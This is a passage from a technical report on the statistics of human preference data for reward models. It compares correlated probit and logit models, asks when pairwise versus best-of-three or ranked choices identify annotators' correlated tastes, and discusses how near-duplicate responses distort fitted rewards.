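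| Mean of B | $\sigma_{AB}$ | $\sigma_{BC}$ | A best | B best | C best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.98 | 0.85 | 62.6% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 54.9% | 30.1% | 15.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 43.0% | 34.2% | 22.7% |

Independent noise of equal size gives the middle row. In the first row, A and B are the least alike, and C is a compromise between them. Annotators who dislike A therefore tend to like B even more than C, so C almost never comes first. In the last row, A is the compromise, so it loses first places to B and C.

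The pairwise data also leave the rewards uncertain. B could be nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, and a policy that multiplies odds by $e^{\beta r}$ would treat these cases differently. The percentages don't look suspicious either, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two predicts 75.7 per cent for the third, and it would take tens of thousands of votes to distinguish that from 76.0.

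### Counting the unknowns

With $n$ options, the correlated probit model has $n-1$ gaps between means and $n(n-1)/2$ variances and covariances of the utility differences. Fixing the unit removes one of these, which leaves

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n - 2$$

unknowns. There are only $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the data fall short by $n-2$ numbers. That is also the number of independent ways to move the means once their zero and unit are fixed, as in the construction above.

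| Options | Unknowns in the correlated probit model | Pairwise percentages | Unknowns in the logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 53 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 208 | 190 | 19 |

Collecting more votes doesn't add any percentages, and adding options makes the shortfall larger.

The last column shows why pairs can still refute the Bradley-Terry model. With ten options, the model has to fit 45 percentages with nine rewards, so it can't fit most conceivable sets of percentages. A violation of strong transitivity, for instance, refutes the model, but satisfying strong transitivity proves little, as the example of A, B and C shows.

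The theorem is about a covariance matrix whose entries can take any valid values. If $\Sigma$ comes from tastes for a few known features, pairs can be enough. In the random-taste model from earlier in the report, the standardized gap is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\bar w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Omega\,\delta + 2s^2}}, \qquad \delta = \varphi_i - \varphi_j ,$$

and the number of unknowns depends on the number of features, not on the number of responses. Suppose the average taste $\bar w$ is not zero and annotators compare pairs with every kind of feature difference $\delta$. They split evenly exactly when $\bar w\cdot\delta = 0$, which reveals the direction of $\bar w$. The other percentages then determine $\Omega$ and $s^2$ up to the common unit. The assumption that the average reward is linear in the known features does most of the work here. With so many features that the model can give the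 responses any means and any covariances, the ambiguity returns.

### From rankings of three to a covariance matrix

The positive theorem uses the probabilities of all six rankings of three options. Best-of-three choices supply these when combined with pairwise percentages:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ best of three}).$$

This holds because everyone who prefers $j$ to $k$ either puts $j$ first or puts $i$ above $j$. For a single set of three, both kinds of data are necessary. The model has four unknowns, and the best-of-three shares give only two free numbers because they sum to 1. Pairs add three more. A developer could instead ask annotators to rank all three responses, which gives the same information at once.

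The proof then uses geometry. An example is the last row of the earlier table, where A comes first for 43.0 per cent of annotators, B for 34.2 and C for 22.7.

1. Subtract the average of the three utilities from each one. This changes no ranking, and it places every possible set of utilities on a flat plane. Three lines through the centre of the plane mark where two utilities tie, and they cut it into six equal slices. Each slice corresponds to one ranking, and the ranking's probability is the share of a Gaussian cloud that falls inside the slice.

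2. Stretch the plane to make the cloud round. The original cloud is usually oval and off-centre. After stretching, its standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The three lines are still straight and still meet at one point, but the slices now have different angles.

3. Use the pairwise percentages to find how far each line is from the centre of the cloud. The line where A and B tie has 63.8 per cent of the cloud on one side, so its distance from the centre is $\Phi^{-1}(0.638)$, or 0.354. The distance is the same for B and C, and it is 0.707 for A and C.

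4. Use joint probabilities to find the angles between the lines. If two lines keep their distances from the centre while the angle between them grows, the share of the cloud in the wedge between them changes steadily in one direction. Each share therefore corresponds to exactly one angle, and the angle gives the correlation between two utility differences. For A to come first 43.0 per cent of the time, the correlation between $U_A - U_B$ and $U_A - U_C$ must be −0.5. The shares for B and C give corresponding correlations of 0.79 and 0.93.

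5. Draw a triangle whose sides are $\sigma_{AB}$, $\sigma_{BC}$ and $\sigma_{AC}$. The three standard deviations must form a triangle because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. The correlations are the cosines of its angles, which are 120, 38 and 22 degrees. The angles determine the triangle's shape but not its size, so the sides are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4 to 1.

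6. Multiply each side by the distance from step 3 to recover the gaps between the means. A is 0.212 above B, and B is 0.495 above C, which adds up to the gap of 0.707 between A and C. B is therefore 70 per cent of the way from C to A, as in the table.

7. Join the triples. Each triple has its own unit at first, but the triples A, B, C and A, B, D both contain $\sigma_{AB}$. Rescaling the second triple until the two values agree puts both in the same unit. Repeating this through shared pairs gives every $\sigma_{ij}$ and every gap between means in a single unit.

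Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the monotonicity in step 4 by differentiating the wedge's share with respect to its angle. A shorter argument uses a known property of the bivariate normal distribution. As the correlation rises, the probability that both differences are positive rises at a rate equal to their joint density at zero, which is always positive.

The covariance matrix follows from the $\sigma_{ij}$ by algebra. Since each row of $\Sigma$ sums to zero,

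$$\sum_{j}\sigma_{ij}^2 = n\,\Sigma_{ii} + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma), \qquad \Sigma_{ij} = \tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - \sigma_{ij}^2\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Summing the first equation over $i$ gives $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$, and then each variance and covariance follows.

This $\Sigma$ describes how each utility varies relative to the average of all the options. If the noise is independent and has equal variance across options, each pair has a correlation of −0.5 when there are three options and −0.11 when there are ten. A small negative correlation here is therefore not evidence of opposed tastes.

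Sets of three are sufficient under the Gaussian assumption because means and pairwise covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Without that assumption, four options have 24 possible rankings and so 23 free probabilities, but all the pairs and triples together supply only 14 numbers, which leaves much of the distribution unknown. Choices among three can also be used to test the assumption, since each triple and its three pairs give five numbers for four unknowns.

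### How many rankings it takes

Identifiability concerns unlimited data. For finite data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and can choose which triples people rank. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it estimates every mean and every entry of $\Sigma$ to within $\varepsilon$ if the number of rankings is at least

$$C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}.$$

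Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of any ranking of any three options.

The factor is $n^2$ rather than $n^3$ because the algorithm needs only some of the roughly $n^3/6$ triples. For each option, it arranges the others in a binary tree, and people rank that option together with each pair of neighbours in the tree. With 100 options, this takes at most 9,800 different triples out of 161,700. The trees also keep the chains of shared pairs short, with lengths that grow only with $\log n$. This limits how far errors accumulate when the algorithm converts every triple to the same unit.

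The bound's dependence on $\gamma^{-24}$ is much less favourable. Three options have six possible rankings, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and $\gamma^{-24}$ is at least about $5\times10^{18}$. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Near-copies make $\gamma$ small because a dissimilar option rarely ranks between them. In the earlier example of three equally good options, two of which have a correlation of 0.95, each ranking that places the third option between the similar pair has a probability of 3.6 per cent. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-paraphrases, where correlation matters most.

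This is an upper bound for the worst case, and real estimates may need far less data. In the table of three models with identical percentages, A's share differs by about 12 points between the second and third rows. About 270 best-of-three choices would reduce the 95 per cent margin of error to 6 points.

A lower bound shows that the factor $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable. The proof compares two models with equal means. In one, the noise is independent, while in the other a single pair of options has a covariance of $\varepsilon$. Rankings that don't include both options have the same probabilities in both models, so only rankings that do include both help distinguish the models. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05 and there are fewer than about 300 rankings for each pair, then for any method there is some covariance matrix on which it has at least a 5 per cent chance of an error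 of 0.0125 or more.

Each ranking covers three pairs, so 1,000 options would need about 50 million rankings. The lower bound doesn't involve $\gamma$, so it doesn't show how much of the factor $\gamma^{-24}$ is necessary and how much comes from the method of proof.

For chatbots, the requirement that every pair of responses appear together is a greater obstacle than the number of rankings. The requirement is practical for a fixed catalogue of films or dishes, but the covariances for new responses have to come from features, and the bound for an unrestricted $\Sigma$ no longer applies.

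### Predicting a person's next choice

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether knowing the correlations helps predict an individual's choices. For each test user, they took six items, gave the model the user's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the user preferred. A correlated probit model can use the ranking by keeping only the combinations of utilities that agree with it, then finding which of the other two items has the higher utility more often. If a user ranks several items from one group highly, a positive correlation makes another item from that group more likely to be preferred. A logit model treats the noise as independent, so the ranking doesn't change its prediction and it always predicts the more popular item.

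They first used simulated data, for which they knew the true means and covariances. The table gives the median accuracy of three models.

| Means | Covariance matrix | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Identity (independent, equal variances) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Independent, random variances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Correlations of ±1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
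| Zero | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Random | Identity (independent, equal variances) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random | Independent, random variances | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Random | Correlations of ±1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The third row shows the largest advantage for best-of-three data. With correlations of ±1 and equal means, the items form two groups, and every user likes one group and dislikes the other. A ranking of four items usually reveals which group the user likes. Two items from the same group have identical utilities, so the choice between them is random. For eight items split evenly between the groups, even perfect knowledge of the model would give an accuracy of only about 0.79. The probit model trained on pairs does no better than chance, as the theorem implies for equal means. Its accuracy quartiles are 0.45 and 0.54, which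 fits the researchers' observation that the covariances it learned depended on its starting values.

With unequal means, however, pairs carry some information about correlation. In the seventh row, the noise cancels when both items come from the same camp, so everyone prefers the item with the higher mean, while preferences between camps are less one-sided. The pairwise probit model can use these unanimous preferences to infer which items belong together, and it matches the best-of-three model at 0.95, against 0.79 for logit. In the last row, the pairwise probit model gains 5 points over logit, while the best-of-three model gains 8. The negative theorem shows that more than one covariance matrix can fit the pairwise data, but these matrices may be similar enough to give good predictions.

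The fifth row shows the danger of fitting a flexible model to data that can't determine its parameters. The noise there is independent with equal variances, as the logit model assumes, and differs only in shape. The pairwise probit model learned correlations that didn't exist and was 4 points less accurate. Using best-of-three data eliminated this loss of accuracy.

### Sushi, jokes and films

The real data came from four public collections: sushi rankings, joke ratings, and film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens. The researchers converted the ratings into rankings and broke ties at random. If a user gave two films four stars each, the recorded preference between them was therefore random, which limits how accurate any model can be.

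| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A, in which every user ranked every item | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sushi B (two versions) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens (six versions) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Netflix (six versions) | 0.59–0.62 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.59–0.62 |

The researchers emphasize that best-of-three data greatly improved the probit model, but it only brought the model about level with logit. Across all 16 versions, the best-of-three probit had the same median accuracy as logit in 14, was 2 points better on sushi A and was 1 point worse on one version of MovieLens. The pairwise probit was less accurate than logit every time, by 1 to 5 points. The researchers attribute the small gain over logit to strong differences in average popularity, since knowing an individual's tastes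 adds little when most people agree on the better item.

Some of the correlations the model learned are plausible. In the Netflix data, the correlation is 0.57 between the two volumes of *Kill Bill*, 0.66 between two of the *Lord of the Rings* films, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. The MovieLens results look noisier, since the strongest positive correlations include *GoldenEye* with *Father of the Bride Part II* and *City Slickers II* with *Little Women*. The most extreme of many estimates tend to have larger errors, so sensible examples among them are weak evidence that the whole matrix is accurate.

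None of these datasets contains preferences between a language model's responses. The closest test used films, each represented by a language-model embedding of its text description, which is a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. The best-of-three probit had the same median accuracy as logit in all six of these cases. This doesn't rule out a benefit for chatbots, where annotators may disagree more and near-copies are more common, but film ratings are not enough to estimate its size.

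### Choosing a menu

Correlation can matter more for choosing a set of options than for predicting a preference between two. Suppose a restaurant can offer only a few kinds of sushi and each customer will pick a favourite from the menu. The restaurant wants to maximize the average utility of that favourite. For two options with the same mean $\mu$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U_1, U_2)] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

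A second dish adds little if it appeals to the same customers as the first. If each utility has unit variance, a second option adds 0.18 when the correlation is 0.9, 0.56 when the two are independent, and 0.69 when the correlation is −0.5.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues calculated the best menus for sushi A under each model. The best menu of one was fatty tuna under all of them. For a menu of two, the logit model gave fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two items with its highest rewards. The pairwise probit gave eel and fatty tuna. The best-of-three probit gave sea urchin and a type of tuna, though it is unclear which type, because the paper calls it "maguro (fatty tuna)" but elsewhere uses *maguro* for ordinary tuna and *toro* for fatty tuna. The best-of-three model had learned that customers disagree strongly about sea urchin, and that those who like it tend to be less keen on tuna.

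When the best-of-three model chose menus of two or three sushi, more test users found their favourite on the menu. The researchers note that this isn't a direct measure of welfare, because someone may hardly mind getting a second choice. Still, the result favours the correlated model more than its 2-point gain in accuracy does. It is also closer to what happens when a chatbot shows a user several drafts, where paraphrases of the best draft would waste the remaining places.

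### When earlier answers help

Predicting a user's next choice from an earlier ranking works only if the noise represents lasting taste. If people instead draw new noise for every judgement, the noise for two paraphrases might still be correlated within each judgement, so $\Sigma$ would still affect the shares in a choice among three. But the noise in a user's ranking on Monday would be independent of the noise in their choice on Tuesday, so the ranking would not improve on the logit model's prediction.

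The experiments don't test this distinction. Each simulated user had a single set of utilities, so tastes were stable by design. In the sushi data, one ranking per user supplied both the known and the hidden preferences, so the measured accuracy would be the same even if a person's tastes had changed by the next day.

The negative theorem concerns the separate percentage for each pair. If annotators have lasting tastes, a developer can also avoid this limit by recording who made each comparison. An annotator with lasting tastes who prefers A to B and A to C would also choose A from all three, so the share of annotators who give both answers is A's best-of-three share. Pair percentages pooled across annotators don't reveal that share. This method requires the same people to judge overlapping pairs, so it doesn't work for datasets with only one comparison per prompt.

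If part of the noise is inconsistency that varies each time a person chooses, linked pairs reveal only the correlation that comes from lasting taste. Best-of-three choices reflect both lasting taste and this inconsistency. Collecting both kinds of data could therefore help a developer separate stable disagreement between people from changes of mind.

### Types of annotator

A similar problem arises when a developer wants to divide annotators into types, such as those who like short answers and those who like long ones. In their survey of preference-learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that pairwise preferences can't identify the distribution of types and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses. They credit this result to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* and say it motivates methods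 that fit a mixture of annotator types within DPO.

For example, half the annotators in one population might rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, while the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Annotators split evenly on every pair in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two. But when annotators choose the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks C. If a developer wants a chatbot to compromise on the response everyone ranks second, but mistakes the first population for the second, the chatbot will give C, which half the annotators rank last.

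Raheja and Pochhi state the result without conditions on the number of types or how each type chooses, but such conditions can matter. Suppose there are two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards. With $n$ responses, the unknowns are $2(n-1)$ reward gaps and the relative size of the two groups. Three responses give three pairwise percentages for five unknowns, so pairs can't determine the types. Five responses give ten percentages for nine unknowns, so counting alone no longer rules out determining the types from pairs. Choices among three aren't always sufficient either. If the types can be any mixture of rankings of four responses, there are again 14 numbers for 23 unknowns, and the developer needs rankings of all four or an assumption that limits the possible types.

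## Fitting a logit reward model to choices among three or more responses

Choices among several responses arise when, for example, a language model drafts replies for a customer-service agent, who sends one of them. A correlated probit model can learn from best-of-three choices which responses appeal to the same people. A logit model has no parameter for this correlation, so fitting one to the same choices distorts the rewards. Xu and colleagues show that a logit model fitted to choices from longer menus can rank responses in the opposite order to the majority's preference.

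### A split majority

Suppose 60 per cent of people like responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally and dislike $y_3$, while the other 40 per cent like only $y_3$. If all three are on offer, the majority divides its votes evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model fits these shares exactly with

$$r_3 - r_1 = \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.29 ,$$

and therefore ranks $y_3$ first. If the same people choose between $y_2$ and $y_3$ alone, 60 per cent pick $y_2$. The fitted gap is then $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, and the order is right.

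This is the red bus/blue bus problem again. Because of IIA, the model applies the full menu's odds of 4 to 3 to a pair, so it predicts that 57 per cent of people prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already fits the training choices perfectly. To find the error, the developer would have to test the model on a different menu, such as a pair, because held-out choices from the same menu would not expose it.

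### When the order reverses

Xu and colleagues generalise the example to two kinds of response. Each person likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of that kind. A language model writes the $K$ responses on each menu independently, and each has probability $\zeta$ of being the kind that the majority likes. With unlimited data, the fit ranks the minority's kind first if the majority's share of the population is below

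$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K} .$$

If both kinds of response had the same reward, the logit model would predict that, on menus containing both, the majority's kind wins at a rate equal to its average share of the responses. If it wins less often than that, raising the reward of the minority's kind improves the fit. Because the log-likelihood is concave, its maximum must then be where the minority's kind has the higher reward.

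The table gives the majority needed for a correct ranking when 80 per cent of the sampled responses are of the majority's kind.

| Responses per menu | Majority must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

The threshold is 50 per cent for pairs, whatever the value of $\zeta$, but for longer menus it rises with $\zeta$. The error is therefore more likely when the language model already writes mostly what the majority likes.

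Xu and colleagues simulated a population with a 60 per cent majority and $\zeta = 0.8$. With menus of three, this population is exactly at the threshold, where unlimited data would give both kinds the same reward. With menus of four, the minority's kind gets a reward 0.30 higher.

They prove that below the threshold, both standard RLHF and DPO produce a policy that writes only the minority's kind of response as the dataset grows. This result depends on how they set the KL penalty. Their objective multiplies the reward by the number of training examples but keeps the penalty's weight fixed, so the penalty becomes negligible relative to the reward as data accumulate. If $\beta$ stayed at 1, a reward lead of 0.30 for the minority's kind would only reduce the majority's kind from 80 to 75 per cent of the policy's responses.

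### Three informative answers and one concise one

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They built two training sets of 800 queries each from these answers. Each query in the first set contained one answer from each model, and each query in the second contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

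GPT-4 also served as the annotator. The experimenters instructed it, with probability 0.7, to choose as someone who wanted to learn more about the question, and otherwise as someone who wanted a concise answer. In both formats, it picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters then trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 pairs of new answers.

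The reward model trained on pairs predicted the annotator's choice about 70 per cent of the time and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The one trained on menus of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. GPT-4 wrote 75 per cent of the answers on those menus but received only about 70 per cent of the choices, so the best logit fit puts GPT-3.5 ahead by

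$$\log\frac{0.3}{0.7/3} \approx 0.25 .$$

The paper's illustration of this contains an error. It supposes that an annotator picks the concise answer from a pair with probability 2/5, and states that under IIA, adding another two informative answers would raise this probability to 2/3. IIA would lower it to 2/11. The 2/3 comes from the reverse inference. If the concise answer gets 2/5 of the choices on a menu of four, a logit model implies that it would win 2/3 of the time in a pair.

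The reversal also requires the three informative answers to be close substitutes. Suppose the annotators follow a nested logit model with those three answers in one nest, and 70 per cent prefer an informative answer to the concise one when shown only those two. The fitted order reverses only if the correlation within the nest exceeds about 0.95. At a correlation of 0.8, the fitted order is correct, but the fit predicts a majority of 56 per cent instead of 70. If only 60 per cent prefer the informative answer, a correlation of 0.6 is enough to reverse the order.

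The simulated annotator had instructions about only one quality, so it probably treated the informative answers as more interchangeable than people would, since people might also care about tone or accuracy. Every menu had the same three-to-one composition, and the published results come from a single prompt, although Xu and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results. The experiment therefore demonstrates the error with a real language model but doesn't show how often it would occur with human annotators.

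### Turning choices and rankings into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice among three or more responses into several pairwise choices, which they think might be more robust. Whether this works depends on what the annotators reported.

If people named only a favourite, the developer knows that it beat every other response but not how the others compare. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes converting such a choice into pairs by matching the favourite with every other response or with one drawn at random. Both methods are sound under the logit model. IIA implies that on any menu containing $i$ and $j$, people choose $i$ $e^{r_i - r_j}$ times as often as $j$. The pairs in which $i$ beats $j$ therefore outnumber those in which $j$ beats $i$ by the same factor, as they would if people had compared the two directly.

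When IIA fails, the conversion preserves the error. In the example, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ in 30 per cent of the choices and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ in 40 per cent, so the fitted gap is again 0.29. On the menus of four, each choice of GPT-3.5 produces three wins over GPT-4, while each choice of GPT-4 produces one win over GPT-3.5 and two over GPT-4's own other answers. GPT-3.5 therefore averages 0.9 wins over GPT-4 per query, and GPT-4 averages 0.7 wins over GPT-3.5. Drawing one loser at random from each choice lowers these averages to 0.30 and 0.23 but leaves their ratio unchanged.

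Full rankings solve the problem. If people rank responses by utility, the share who put $y_1$ above $y_3$ equals the share who would choose $y_1$ if offered only those two. This holds for noise of any shape, size or correlation, as long as a response's utility doesn't depend on which other responses are offered. The next table compares the possible fits for the example, where the true share preferring $y_3$ to $y_1$ is 40 per cent.

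| What people report | What the developer fits | $r_3 - r_1$ | Predicted share preferring $y_3$ to $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a pair | Bradley-Terry | −0.41 | 40% |
| Best of three | Softmax | 0.29 | 57% |
| Best of three | Bradley-Terry, winner against each loser | 0.29 | 57% |
| Full ranking | Bradley-Terry, all pairs | −0.41 | 40% |
| Full ranking | Bradley-Terry, second place against third | No finite value | 0% |
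| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | −0.69 | 33% |

If the logit model were true, every row would lead to the same answer with enough data. A developer with full rankings can therefore test the model by fitting them in several ways. Large differences between the fits are evidence against the model.

The Plackett-Luce fit gets the order right here but exaggerates the gap. People who dislike $y_3$ rank it below both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the model counts this as two separate losses, although both reflect the same taste. Near-copies score lower when people name only a favourite, because they split the vote, but higher when a Plackett-Luce model is fitted to full rankings. If only 45 per cent of people liked $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Plackett-Luce fit would still rank them above $y_3$.

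### Which pairs to keep

A ranking of ten responses contains 45 pairs, and a developer may not want to process them all. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) shows which selections of pairs, chosen by rank position, give the right rewards with unlimited data. The paper assumes that the noise is independent across responses, and which selections work depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

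- With Gumbel noise, the selection must consist of complete blocks. A block compares the response in one position with every response below it. Pairing the winner with every loser is the block for first place, and all the blocks together contain every pair.
- With mirror-image Gumbel noise, each block compares the response in one position with every response above it.
- With noise that is symmetric around its mean, such as Gaussian noise, only the full set of pairs works.

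The first case follows from the Plackett-Luce formula, in which each position is a softmax choice from the responses still left.

Comparing only neighbours in the ranking breaks up the blocks. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that, under the Plackett-Luce model, this method gives the right rewards only if all the responses are equally good. In the tide example, 73 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, but A wins only 68 per cent of the comparisons in which the two are neighbours. When A beats B, the third answer often falls between them, and those rankings are not counted.

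With independent Gaussian noise, using only winner-against-loser pairs causes little error on short menus. In the earlier example with means of 1, 0 and 0, the best option wins 76.0 per cent of direct comparisons with either rival. It wins 77.6 per cent of the winner-against-loser pairs from menus of three, and about 82 per cent of those from menus of ten. In the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, where the noise is correlated, using these pairs causes an error of 17 percentage points on menus of three.

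Using all pairs also avoids the integrals that make Gaussian models slow to fit. In experiments with normal noise, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia found that their pair-based algorithm ran much faster than a simulation-based likelihood method. Their algorithm's rankings were about as accurate and sometimes more accurate.

The earlier paper by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tests the methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The researchers treated the Plackett-Luce fit to the whole dataset as the correct answer and measured how close each method came to it on samples. The likelihood method came closest, followed by all pairs and then neighbours. On artificial data that followed the Plackett-Luce model, the all-pairs method had done as well as the likelihood method. The researchers attribute the difference to the Plackett-Luce model's poor fit to the sushi data. The likelihood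 method also had an advantage on the sushi data because it was used to compute the correct answer.

### The price of splitting a ranking

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare two ways to fit a reward model to rankings of $K$ responses. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of each ranking. The other splits each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them as if they were separate comparisons. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT.

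Zhu and colleagues assume that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, the error in both methods' reward estimates shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rankings. The Plackett-Luce fit is more precise in large samples. Their error bound for it grows faster with $K$ than their bound for the pairwise fit, but they think this is because the proof is loose.

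Splitting rankings into pairs loses a modest amount of precision. If all the responses are equally good, the pairwise fit needs about 4 per cent more rankings than the Plackett-Luce fit to reach the same precision for $K = 3$, 6 per cent more for $K = 4$ and 12 per cent more for $K = 7$. But the pairwise fit recovers the pairwise percentages whenever some set of rewards can match them, even if the rest of the Plackett-Luce model is false. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile for text, where near-copies are common.

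The developer does have to calculate the uncertainty differently, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. A standard error that treats them as separate comparisons is too small. When the responses are equally good, the true standard error is 1.15 times that estimate for rankings of $K = 3$ responses and 1.63 times for $K = 7$.

Splitting a ranking also discards the information about correlation that the six orderings of three responses contain. A developer who wants to estimate $\Sigma$ should therefore store the full rankings.

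### Near-copies in pairwise data

Comparing responses in pairs stops near-copies from splitting a vote, but near-copies can still distort training. Xu and colleagues give an example using inclusive learning, which aims to produce a policy whose responses reflect the diversity of people's preferences and takes the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy as the reward. Suppose one idea has 10 equivalent phrasings and another has 100, and 60 per cent of people prefer any phrasing of the first idea to any phrasing of the second. The fit makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13 per cent of the time.

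Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, fails in the same way. They expect both methods to favour long responses, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express can be phrased in more ways than one that takes ten. DPO avoids this failure because it measures each response's probability relative to the starting model's, which is also spread over the phrasings.

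Adding near-copies of a response to the dataset can still change an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When every pair is sampled equally often, the fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates, so a copy of one response counts as an extra opponent for all the others. Suppose 70 per cent of people rank blue first, then red, then green, and 30 per cent rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue's win rates sum to 1.4 and red's to 1.3, so blue ranks first. Adding a second, indistinguishable shade of green raises the sums to 2.1 for blue and 2.3 for red, so red ranks first.

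Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 2025) define a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every fitted reward by as little as desired. They prove that the standard fit fails this test even when the data match the population's pairwise percentages exactly. Their remedy multiplies the loss for each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ by $w(x_1)\,w(x_2)$, where $w(x)$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to $x$ than to any other response in the dataset.

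For instance, take responses at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a response at (0.9,1), close to the third, its weight is 0.395 and the third's falls to 0.025. The other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. Most of the new response's weight comes from the third, so the total weight near that corner rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. In the colour example, the two shades of green would share the weight of one, and blue would stay first.

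Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes gradually across the space. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, using the same model to simulate three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions about art overtook them when near-copies were added. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed.

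Like the Oppenheimer experiment, this case study has one prompt and no human annotators. Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is, and a language model's answers to such a prompt might normally be more balanced. Their proof also requires many comparisons of every pair of responses, whereas each description in the experiment had only one data point. They suggest grouping similar responses so that each group has enough comparisons.

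The weighted fit still ranks responses by win rates, but each opponent now counts according to its weight. This stabilises the ranking, though it may not match the majority's preference. In the earlier colour example with a 60 to 40 split, equal weights for the three colours would still put red first. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweight the Bradley-Terry loss for a different purpose, to make the result consistent with unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities, and that they also analyse clones.

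Weighting each training example doesn't repair a logit fit to best-of-three choices. If every menu contains $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, all the examples get the same weight and the shares remain 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The correction has to go inside the softmax. If $n_i$ is the number of responses on the menu that are near-copies of response $i$, counting $i$ itself, the developer can fit

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}/n_i}{\sum_j e^{r_j}/n_j} .$$

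Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are 2 and $n_3$ is 1, so the fitted gap becomes $\log(0.4/0.6)$, the same gap as fitting to pairs gives. This is roughly what nested logit does when the responses in a nest are almost perfectly correlated and equally good.

Both corrections depend on a measure of similarity that matches what annotators care about. Procaccia and colleagues measure the distance between the responses' embeddings. Two answers that differ only in a date may have nearly identical embeddings even though one is right and the other wrong. Annotators would not be indifferent between them, so a correction that treated them as copies would model the annotators' choices incorrectly.
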